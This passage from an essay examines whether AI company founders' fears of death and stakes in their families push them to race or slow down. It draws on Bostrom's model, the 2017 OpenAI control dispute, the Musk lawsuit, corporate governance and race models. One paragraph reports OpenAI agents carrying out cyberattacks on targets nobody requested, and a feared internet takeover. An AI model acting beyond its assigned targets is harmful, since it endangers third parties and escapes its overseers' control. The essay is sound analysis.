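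Häggström also doubts that most people want what the model assumes. He expects that an average person would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster they would accept in order to live to 1,000, and would not accept even 1 per cent. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. By Bostrom's reckoning, he has more reason to hurry than a younger person. His opposition shows that people do not always prefer the date that would maximise their own life expectancy.

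Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Bostrom openly adopts a person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal view for later work. In 2003, though, he argued that on the impersonal view even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Häggström says Bostrom is still responsible for choosing which analysis to publish now.

However, the omission may make the model more realistic for a founder, because someone who is afraid of losing a parent is not thinking about people who might live in a thousand years. Even if the model is a bad guide to what society should do, it could still describe what a frightened founder would be tempted to do.

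One critic in an online discussion of the paper imagined a different deal, in which 97 per cent of people die for certain and the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. The simple model rates this deal as equal to the original gamble, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected share of the population that would die. Yet almost everyone would find the deal monstrous. The critic thought the original gamble was even worse, because under the deal the surviving 3 per cent could at least have children and rebuild.

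Bostrom replied to the critic that he had never meant the simple model to show that a 97 per cent risk was acceptable. It showed only that life expectancy would rise, and his later models included more of what matters. He added that killing people at random might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results were the same. The deal would also leave people with extremely unequal lives.

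His distinction between killing people and allowing technology to advance helps a bystander more than a founder, because a founder who orders the launch is doing more than allowing it. Jones admits a related weakness in his own model, which treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. He says many people see these differently, and that accounting for their view could lead to lower limits.

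The critic who imagined the deal also feared that the model would imply postponing the launch forever, since the people alive each year would want the same delay again. The simple version doesn't have this problem, because the acceptable risk stays the same while the actual risk falls towards it.

A more damaging complaint is that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. He agrees that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would soon fall by 90 per cent, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch. A founder afraid of dying would then have much less reason to hurry.

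### What leaders say about death and disease

MIT Technology Review reported in 2023 that Sam Altman had invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, a company that hopes to add ten healthy years to human life. The investment is better evidence that he values longer lives than saying so in an interview would be, because it cost him money. But it is not evidence that he has hurried OpenAI. If Retro succeeds, the people he cares about could wait longer for a safe superintelligence.

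Hassabis told the American television programme 60 Minutes in 2025 that AI might help end disease within about a decade. He described a benefit to everyone and did not say he was afraid for himself or his family. Any company that sells AI has a commercial reason to talk about cures, so remarks like this would be common even among leaders who never thought about their own deaths.

Musk's remark that he would want to be there to see advanced AI, even if it turned out badly, is closer to curiosity than to fear of death. In the models, a person loses everything in an AI catastrophe. Someone who valued just seeing the outcome would lose less, and could accept a higher risk. They would also have a reason to hurry, since they might die before advanced AI arrives. Musk's remark shows that he has this wish, but not that it made xAI move faster.

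Dario Amodei has been much more specific about his own life. His father died in 2006 after a long illness, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). Within four years, a new treatment could cure 95 per cent of patients with the disease, which had previously killed half of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that he has survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago, and says of AI's benefits, "I feel the urgency personally."

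The death of Amodei's father seems to have changed Amodei's career. Big Technology reports that he switched his graduate work at Princeton from theoretical physics to biology after his father died. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he went into biology to find treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected him and his family. He moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up that work. He made these choices years before he had a company to defend, so they are more convincing evidence of his motive than an account a chief executive gives only after becoming famous.

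The evidence that his father's death made him build AI faster is weaker, though he sounded in a hurry in 2025. He told Big Technology that being called a doomer who wanted to slow things down made him "really angry", because his father had died of something that became curable soon afterwards. He said he warned about the risks "so that we don't have to slow down".

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown and gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable group could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. His father's death and his own illness were the same in both years, so the change in his advice came from what he believed about the danger.

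The waiting rule helps explain how the same fear of death could support both positions. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. He thinks researchers could now use an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. The healthy founder in the table has a 0.6 per cent chance of dying during a two-year wait, so even a completely selfish founder in that position should wait if the delay cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying each year has a 33 per cent chance of dying during the same wait.

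Amodei also thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully companies build AI and how governments oversee it, rather than being fixed. This view makes delay more attractive than in the now-or-never model, as long as the company uses the time well. It could also convince a leader that the danger is acceptable because he will be careful.

Häggström thought glory and ambition drove Amodei more than money did, and he worried that Bostrom's paper might encourage Amodei to go full speed ahead. Amodei has since publicly asked for the opposite. Anthropic's conduct may also have changed, since Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed training. But the delay does not show whether Amodei was thinking about his family, the public or the company's reputation.

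In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that some readers thought the September essay was a marketing ploy before Anthropic sold shares to the public, though he took Amodei's worries at face value. He also reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the proposal. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman says that OpenAI had for weeks been discussing the need to slow down. Four leaders with very different lives took the same position at about the same time. New evidence about the technology, or pressure that all of them felt, explains this better than one man's family history does.

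Amodei's losses could still have influenced when he changed his mind. Researchers can compare many bereaved executives with similar ones who have not lost anyone, but they cannot observe what Amodei would have done if his father had lived long enough to receive the cure. He might have called for a slowdown a year earlier, or he might have stayed in physics and never founded an AI company.

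## The case that a stake in the future becomes a wish to control it

On this view, caring more about the long-term future can make a founder less willing to share control over it. A founder who fears an AI catastrophe has a reason to go slowly, and one who fears dying before AI helps produce new cures has a reason to hurry, but both have a reason to want to set the pace themselves, because a rival or a board might choose the wrong one.

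How a founder responds to a larger stake in the future depends on how much they trust themselves. Suppose a founder thinks the future has an 80 per cent chance of going well if they control the company, and a 70 per cent chance if somebody else does. Control is then worth a tenth of the founder's stake. If the stake is worth 100 units, control is worth 10, and the founder should not fight for it if the fight would lose them 20 units in money, time and friends. If having children triples the stake, control is worth 30 and the fight becomes worthwhile. For a founder who thought others would do better, a larger stake would be a reason to hand over power.

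But both percentages are the founder's own estimates. If several equally capable rivals each overrate themselves by ten percentage points, each will think they have good reason to take charge, but the world will be no better off whichever one wins.

A founder who trusts only their own judgement has no obvious reason to pass control to their children. To do so, they would have to either believe that the children share their values or care more about the family's position than about who would decide best.

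### The 2017 negotiations at OpenAI

The best-documented example is a dispute among OpenAI's founders, who included Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They started OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2017 they thought they would need billions of dollars of computing power to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people in any subject. They agreed that they should form a for-profit company next, but not on who would control it.

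OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails while Musk was suing it, so one side chose which ones the public saw first. On 4 September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and OpenAI, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 per cent. About a week later, Musk wrote to Sutskever that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly.

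Musk wanted to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three more seats. The board would grow to 12 members and probably to 16, at which point Musk would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. But under his rules, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Musk's four appointees would have been a majority of the first seven directors and could have blocked every newcomer, so the quick change of control he promised depended on his consent.

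On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the plan could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want that, but they thought the negotiation had shown how important absolute control was to him. He had also argued that they had power because they could leave. They answered that once the company was on track to build AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the warning about absolute control from the court record, so OpenAI's selection is not the only source for it.

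Musk replied nine minutes later that this was the final straw and that he would stop funding OpenAI until it committed to remaining a nonprofit. Brockman later told the jury that Musk stormed out of a confrontation that year after the others refused him absolute control. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," Brockman said, according to AFP's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial*.

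In the letter, Sutskever and Brockman also asked Altman why the title of chief executive was so important to him and how AGI connected to his political goals. Altman testified in 2026 that he had been considering a run for governor of California at the time. Sutskever and Brockman also admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions, and that they had not pushed Musk on control because they thought their own shares were good enough. For a while, then, their financial stake made them less watchful about power. Brockman's stake in OpenAI is now worth $30 billion.

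The letter also expresses fear that a rival will misuse AGI, which can easily become a reason to want control of it oneself. Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk that he worried about Hassabis creating an AGI dictatorship, and said they shared the worry. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied that Musk's safety concerns grew sharper "whenever someone else had the wheel", in the words of Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Savitt was paid to make Musk look bad, but the emails fit his suggestion.

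### Why Musk wanted control

Musk gave the court two reasons for wanting control of the company: he wanted to be sure it took the right direction, and he was providing nearly all the money (Delouya and Gold, 2026, *Musk testifies for a second day in a suit*). The second reason is ordinary, since many investors who put up most of the money ask for control. The first suggests that he cared where the technology went and did not trust others to direct it.

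Altman's explanation was similar but less flattering. According to Quartz, he testified that Musk was generally unwilling to trust other people with important decisions and had decided to work only on companies he controlled. Sutskever told the court that Musk thought his other businesses had suffered when he gave up some control. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that Musk wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. If that is right, this very long-term goal gave him a reason to seek a large share of OpenAI, whether or not he had children.

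The evidence about Musk's children is much thinner. Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that his co-founders had once asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI when he died. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) quotes Altman recalling that Musk said "something like" he had not thought about it a ton, "but maybe I should pass it to my children". The Irish Times' *Elon Musk made ‘hair-raising’ demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies* (2026) gives the wording as "maybe control would pass to my children". The first version describes something Musk might choose to do, but the second could just describe ordinary inheritance.

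Altman was recalling a conversation from more than eight years earlier, while defending himself against Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI had made the same claim that January, but the remark does not appear in the notes it published with the claim. It is also absent from the letter of 20 September, although Sutskever and Brockman raised matters in it as small as which of Musk's companies might buy a chip start-up. The remark is therefore one side's recollection. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports Altman as saying that Musk wanted control to pass to his children, which is stronger than the words Bloomberg quotes.

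Even if Altman remembered the conversation perfectly, the remark is poor evidence that Musk wanted to keep control of AGI in his family. A father who sought control for his children's sake would probably have thought about what would happen when he died. The remark is better evidence of a different danger, that control over AGI could pass to a founder's heirs because nobody had planned anything else.

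### Musk's defence and the verdict

Musk told jurors that he had meant his majority stake to shrink quickly as new investors joined. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports his claim that the co-founders broke their agreement because they wanted as much of the company as possible for themselves. His email gives him some support, since he wrote that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they invited onto the board was truly against them. But Altman testified that Musk would not promise in writing to give up long-term control.

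After the talks failed, Musk proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. He founded xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI the next year, alleging that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". He wanted the court to remove both men from their posts and send more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit arm.

On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, the verdict form required jurors to stop once they found the claims late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. The verdict also does not settle whose account of 2017 is right.

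Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Because other claims in the case were still open, he first asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the ones he had lost. Some months later, Mondaq reported that she had not granted it and that he had not yet filed a notice of appeal. In July she appointed another judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate the remaining claims, which mostly concern competition (MLex, 2026). Musk's companies also have a separate competition case against OpenAI in Texas, set for trial on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

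Savitt asked Musk during the trial whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said it created "some safety risk", and agreed that xAI had the same problem. He had accepted a risk in his own company that he criticised in OpenAI. He may have thought his control made the risk smaller, or he may have needed the money to compete.

### Family ties inside the companies

Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children and an executive at his companies. She was his liaison to OpenAI in 2017 and joined its board after he left. OpenAI says she helped it "navigate Elon's moods" and stepped down when he was preparing to launch xAI. Her testimony showed that she and Musk had been romantically connected for far longer than the public knew, and that she had passed him information about OpenAI after he left. CNN's coverage, in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), describes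 her as hiding "a major secret" while on the board in 2022. Musk later added her to his lawsuit as a plaintiff, according to Fortune (2025).

Boards usually manage conflicts of interest by asking directors to disclose them and stay out of affected decisions. This works only if the other directors know enough about the conflict. According to OpenAI, Zilis left when Musk became a direct competitor, but a director can have divided loyalties long before then. Her case shows how a family tie can complicate oversight, though not that she put Musk's interests ahead of OpenAI's in any particular vote.

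Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela both sit on Anthropic's board. Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, joined the staff in early 2025 to work on safety policy. He had joined OpenAI's board in 2017, when Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker he helped run, gave OpenAI $30 million. Dario worked at OpenAI at the time, and Open Philanthropy disclosed in its grant announcement that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and several colleagues founded Anthropic.

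Disclosure lets outsiders judge a conflict of interest, but it does not remove it. If Anthropic's directors ever had to decide whether to dismiss Dario Amodei, his sister would be one of the people deciding. How much that mattered would depend on how many directors were independent of the family.

### Who can replace the leader

The leading companies differ greatly in who could remove the person in charge and what would happen to control if that person died.

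| Company | Who can replace the leader | Control after the leader's death |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its board, which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints | Stays with the foundation |
| Anthropic | Its board, with a trust able to choose most directors | Stays with the board and trust |
| Meta | In practice, only Zuckerberg | Goes with his shares to whomever he has chosen |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | In practice, only Musk | Presumably goes to his heirs or the managers of his trusts |
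| Google DeepMind | Google and its parent company, Alphabet | Stays with Alphabet |

When OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors and owns about a quarter of it, a stake that OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion in January 2026. Altman has no controlling block of shares to leave to anyone. He told the court that his only stake is an indirect one through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. But he sits on the foundation's board, and most of that board's members also joined the company's board after the restructuring, so the foundation's supervision is less independent than the legal separation suggests.

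Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees own no shares in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic gave them the power to elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. If they elected four of seven directors, those four could dismiss Dario Amodei even if he and his sister Daniela voted against it. However, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, so it protects the company less well from nearly all of its investors acting together than from one founder.

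Meta and SpaceX instead give their founders shares with ten votes each, while ordinary shares have one. A founder who owns all the ten-vote shares can outvote all other shareholders with just over 9 per cent of the company. Zuckerberg controls about three-fifths of Meta's votes this way, with less than a sixth of its shares. Before the company first sold shares to the public in 2012, it warned investors that when he died, his shares would pass to the people or entities he had designated.

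Musk has gone further. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares in June, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Drops Apple From AI Antitrust Suit, Keeps Aiming At OpenAI*. Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company* puts his share of the votes at roughly 85 per cent, while a letter from pension funds, described in Fortune (2026), puts it at 79 per cent, with 42 per cent of the equity. Under the company's rules, only holders of ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive or chair, and he owns nearly all of those shares. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Wang and Binnie (2026), in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, that this is unusual because even at companies with a controlling founder, the board can normally dismiss the chief executive, and the founder must then replace the board.

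Shareholders would also struggle to challenge him in court. Mint reports that Texas law lets SpaceX block certain lawsuits unless the shareholders bringing them hold at least 3 per cent of the stock. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Mint expected, a 3 per cent stake would be worth $45 billion.

In 2025 Musk said he wanted enough power to steer Tesla well, but not so much that nobody could throw him out "if I go crazy". By that test, he has too much control at SpaceX. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* (2026) notes that, even without a sudden change, investors cannot know whether Musk, who is 54, will still be a suitable leader at 74 or 84. If a leader had a 2 per cent chance each year of becoming unfit, the chance over 20 years would be about one in three. The article adds that SpaceX's prospectus does not name who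 would take over his votes if he died or became incapacitated.

Hassabis has no comparable power. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and he answers to Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half of its votes, so they have more formal power over DeepMind than Hassabis does. They also set a limit that Musk and Zuckerberg did not. When either founder dies, his ten-vote shares become ordinary ones, although he can leave the votes to the other founder for a short period first.

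A founder's personal stake could matter most where the founder controls the company. If fatherhood made Zuckerberg or Musk more cautious, either could slow his company down without asking anyone, and if it made them hurry, hardly anyone could stop them. Hassabis would need Alphabet's agreement to make either change.

### Giving away the money

Several of these leaders have promised to give away most of their fortunes. In 2010 Zuckerberg signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to donate at least half of their wealth. Musk signed it in 2012 and Altman in 2024. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The Giving Pledge is a moral commitment and is not legally enforceable.

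A founder who keeps such a promise leaves less money to their heirs. Someone with $10 billion who gives away 80 per cent can still leave $2 billion, but each extra billion the company earns for them would add only $200 million to the inheritance. That weakens the financial reason to take risks for the family's sake, but not the desire to spend the money on a cause. Musk would need the $80 billion for his city on Mars whether or not his children inherited anything.

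A pledge to give away shares does not necessarily reduce control either. In 2015 Zuckerberg promised, in a letter to his newborn daughter, to give 99 per cent of his Facebook shares to good causes during his life. The company told investors then that he would control the votes of the shares he moved to his philanthropic organisation, and that he intended to keep his majority of the votes for the foreseeable future.

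A founder can give away most of their shares and still control the company. Suppose a founder owns 40 per cent of a company, all in ten-vote shares, and donates three-quarters of them to a charity, where they become ordinary one-vote shares. The founder would then own only 10 per cent of the company but still hold nearly 53 per cent of the votes.

### Protecting a mission from investors

Founders who keep control often argue that they need it to protect a long-term purpose. Suppose a company could earn $5 billion by releasing a model now, but its chief executive wants to test it for another six months. Investors who care mainly about the money might replace the chief executive, but they cannot replace a founder who has most of the votes. Page used a version of this argument when Google went public in 2004. *Why SpaceX's S-1 Is the Century's Most Important Corporate Document*, a defense of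 Musk in the newsletter amuse on X, adds that he cannot sell his voting power to the highest bidder, because his shares lose their extra votes in almost any sale.

This is a good argument for protecting an AI company from impatient investors, but a weaker one for doing so by giving one person control. A founder with most of the votes can use them to resist investors, but can also use them to release a model early. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get the same protection by giving a foundation and a trust, respectively, power over their boards. Those bodies can outlive a founder and remove one who becomes reckless.

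The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, accepts founder control for a limited time. It wants companies to end extra voting rights within seven years of listing unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them. SpaceX has no such limit, as CII (2026) complained in a letter. But even that reform might come too late for AI, because seven years from SpaceX's listing is 2033, about three years after the date by which Musk expects AI to outsmart humanity.

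The alternatives can also fail, because a body with the legal right to remove a founder may be unable to enforce its decision, as OpenAI's board found when it fired Sam Altman in 2023.

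## The case that competition and institutions matter more than the founder

A founder who holds nearly all the votes at a company can't order a rival to slow down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts chaired by Bengio, notes that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. If so, a founder who slows down for a child's sake may affect which company is ahead more than what the industry builds.

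### Two leaders who would both rather go slowly

Suppose two companies, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100 points to each leader. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one goes fast, it wins nine times out of ten. The risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent if both go slowly, 15 per cent if one goes fast and 20 per cent if both do. Each leader counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 points. The table shows the average score for A's leader first, then for B's.

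| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 45, 45 | −5, 75 |
| A goes fast | 75, −5 | 30, 30 |

Both leaders get 45 points if both go slowly and 30 if both go fast, so they would both prefer to go slowly together. But if B goes slowly, A's leader gets 75 by going fast and 45 by going slowly. If B goes fast, A's leader gets 30 by going fast and loses 5 by going slowly. B's leader faces the same choice, so both go fast. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

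Now suppose A's leader has a child and gives catastrophe more weight, while B's leader does not change.

| Points A's leader loses in a catastrophe | A's choice if B is slow | A's choice if B is fast | What happens | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fast | Fast | Both go fast | 20% |
| 500 | Slow | Fast | Both go fast | 20% |
| 1,000 | Slow | Slow | Only B goes fast | 15% |

Having two children roughly doubled the loss in the earlier example of a founder who also loved a partner and friends, but doubling the weight here would change nothing. Even a tenfold increase would lower the risk by only 5 percentage points, a third of the reduction both companies could achieve together, and would give B a 90 per cent chance of the prize.

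In the middle row, A's leader would now keep an agreement to go slowly. If B's leader also gave catastrophe five times the weight, neither would want to break it. They could still race if each expected the other to. A personal stake could therefore make an agreement possible without making either leader slow down alone.

### What fuller models add

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. When they race, each uses half, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If one company cuts its share almost to zero, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. A rule that held all three to the same low level would reduce the risk to 6 per cent.

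In this model, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With three companies and Gan's other values (r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5), the racing threshold is about 8.3 per cent a month, compared with 0.25 per cent under a common rule. If having children halved every leader's discount rate, the racing threshold would fall only to 7.9 per cent, because almost all of it comes from competition between the companies.

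Giving more weight to the danger has a much larger effect if every leader does it. Gan also considers a case in which all the companies count in full the hazard their own research adds. In a three-company race, this means giving that hazard three times the usual weight. The risk then falls from 75 to 33 per cent, even though the companies are still competing.

These numbers aren't evidence that competition is why real companies move fast, because Gan took the 75 per cent from another group's scenario, assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. With a starting risk of 25 per cent, competition explains less than half of the gap between racing and a common rule, on the average of two calculation methods.

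Two other models leave more room for a leader's attitudes. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that watch each other and can speed up or pause at any time. The companies race when the danger to themselves is low, pace themselves when it is high, and could do either in between. The model counts only lost profits, but Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to society. A leader's stake could matter a great deal when the danger is near the boundary between two of these ranges, and hardly at all when it is far from one.

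*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses "enmity" to measure how much each team minds losing to another. An enmity of 1 means a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and 0 means a team doesn't care who wins. When cutting corners helps enough and teams don't know how capable anyone is, each chooses a safety level of μ / (e × n), where e is enmity, n is the number of teams and μ is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ and enmity are both 1, two teams run a 50 per cent risk of disaster and five run an 80 per cent risk. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk.

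A parent who wants AI to cure a sick child has little reason to care which company finds the cure, so that kind of stake should reduce hostility between rivals. But a parent who fears what a rival would do with the technology has a reason to race harder. The fear in OpenAI's 2017 emails that Demis Hassabis could create a dictatorship is closer to the second case.

There is also a little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which 338 people played a development race in pairs. Each round, players could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and unsafe moves raised their own chance of a setback. The rival's last move predicted who played unsafely, but a separate test of people's appetite for risk did not. Players who had fallen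 behind also seemed more willing to take risks.

This weakly supports the structural argument. The researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and the result for falling behind was significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the game doesn't show how people act when they are afraid for their children.

### Who reaches the top

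Even without pressure from rival companies, the people who become leaders of a risky industry may have been unusually willing to take risks from the start. Suppose ten managers are competing for promotion. Nine run steady projects that each earn $10 million. The tenth runs a project that has a one in three chance of earning $20 million and otherwise earns nothing. The tenth manager earns less on average, but if the board promotes whoever earned the most, that manager has a one in three chance of promotion instead of one in ten.

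Rau, Wu and Ieong (2025), in *Toxic Biases in CEO Selection*, looked for this pattern among American executives. They could not measure appetite for risk directly, so their proxy was whether a chief executive's mother was pregnant in a county with a hazardous-waste site while the waste was building up. Medical research links some of these pollutants to impulsive behaviour later in life, and most families at the time knew little about the danger.

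The exposed managers were more likely to become chief executive through internal promotion than as outside hires. Once in charge, they borrowed more, held less cash and bought more unrelated businesses, and their companies' average returns were lower. These effects reversed after an exposed chief executive died suddenly. The measure of exposure is indirect, since a mother could live in a county with a waste site without absorbing the chemicals. The researchers also couldn't tell which executive had made the risky decisions before a promotion.

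Founders are not promoted into their roles, but a similar filter may operate in AI, because people who think building it is too dangerous are less likely to start an AI company or stay at one. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that two Anthropic employees resigned in the weeks around Amodei's September essay. Jacob Coxon warned that companies were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", and Jon Benton said companies were underinvesting in safety. If the most worried people leave, future leaders will come from the less worried people who remain.

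Selection also makes a founder's later change of heart less likely to affect what a company does. Suppose a founder would accept a 30 per cent risk and believes the actual risk is 10 per cent. If having a child halves the founder's limit to 15 per cent, the founder is much more cautious but keeps building.

However, the study by Rau and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the view that leaders don't matter. If a company takes fewer risks after its chief executive dies, that person must have been influencing how much risk it took.

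### How much chief executives matter

*Upper Echelons* (Hambrick and Mason, 1984) makes the classic argument that a company's strategy partly reflects the people at the top. Executives face more information than they can absorb, so they notice only some of it and interpret that through their own experience and values. Since researchers can rarely observe values, Hambrick and Mason proposed studying visible facts such as age, education, career and financial position. Having children would be a natural addition to that list.

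In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tested whether individual executives affect how companies behave by following about 500 who moved between large American companies. If borrowing rises after an executive joins one company and rises again after the same executive joins the next, the executive is probably the reason. Bertrand and Schoar found such patterns in borrowing, acquisitions and cost-cutting.

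But a board that has already decided to borrow more might hire someone known for borrowing. In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) looked at chief executive departures that boards had not chosen, such as deaths, and found no unusual changes in company policy afterwards. That seems to conflict with the results on exposed executives, but both findings could be right if most chief executives are fairly interchangeable and a few are not.

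Other researchers estimate the CEO effect by dividing the variation in profits among the industry, the company, the year and the chief executive. Luck can distort this calculation. Suppose a computer generates 20 years of random profits for each of many companies, and each company has four chief executives who serve five years apiece. A simple analysis would credit the chief executives with about 15 per cent of the variation in profits, even though they had no effect on it, because some would have a lucky five years.

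Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that much of the CEO effect reported in earlier studies could be chance. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger than Chance*, used a method that gives less weight to short, noisy records and still found a substantial effect. Fitza replied that most of it was chance. It is hard for any statistical method to distinguish talent from a run of luck that lasts a CEO's whole tenure.

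The dispute is of limited help here because it is about profits. A chief executive could double the time a company spends testing its models without changing profits enough to show up in such a study.

Hambrick and Finkelstein's *Managerial Discretion* (1987) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It argues that leaders matter a lot in some companies and very little in others, depending on how much freedom they have to choose. Fast growth gives them more freedom, because there is money to spare and nobody yet knows which strategy is right. Weak regulation and a compliant board also increase it, while large fixed investments and powerful outside backers reduce it.

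Leaders of AI companies have unusual freedom, but they also face unusually strong financial pressure. Their companies are growing quickly under few binding rules, and some have founders whom nobody else can dismiss. But the companies also need enormous amounts of computing power, and the investors who fund it and the cloud companies that supply it expect a return. Zuckerberg can pay for much of it from Meta's advertising business, while a leader who must raise money every year has to keep persuading investors that the company isn't falling behind.

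*Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) found that share returns varied more at companies with more powerful chief executives, and it treated being a founder as one source of power. When fewer people can overrule a chief executive, both good and bad decisions have larger effects. *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) found that founder-led companies invested more in research and development. At an AI company, that could mean more safety research or simply faster progress.

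### The board crisis at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors (Sutskever, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Brockman, the chair, lost his board seat and resigned from the company the same day.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but other people controlled most of what the company needed. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, though it had no seat on the board. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake because they expected to sell shares in a deal valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion.

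Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The evidence is mixed on whether a cautious board lost to a founder who wanted to move faster, as people sometimes describe it. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review the dismissal, attributed it to a breakdown in trust and concluded that the old board had not acted because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

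The crisis shows that a chief executive can survive without legal control if staff and investors support him. But Altman's employees and investors were defending a leader whose plans made their shares more valuable, so their support doesn't show that he could have taken the company in any direction. If he had announced that fatherhood had convinced him to stop training new models for two years, some of the same people might have wanted the board to dismiss him.

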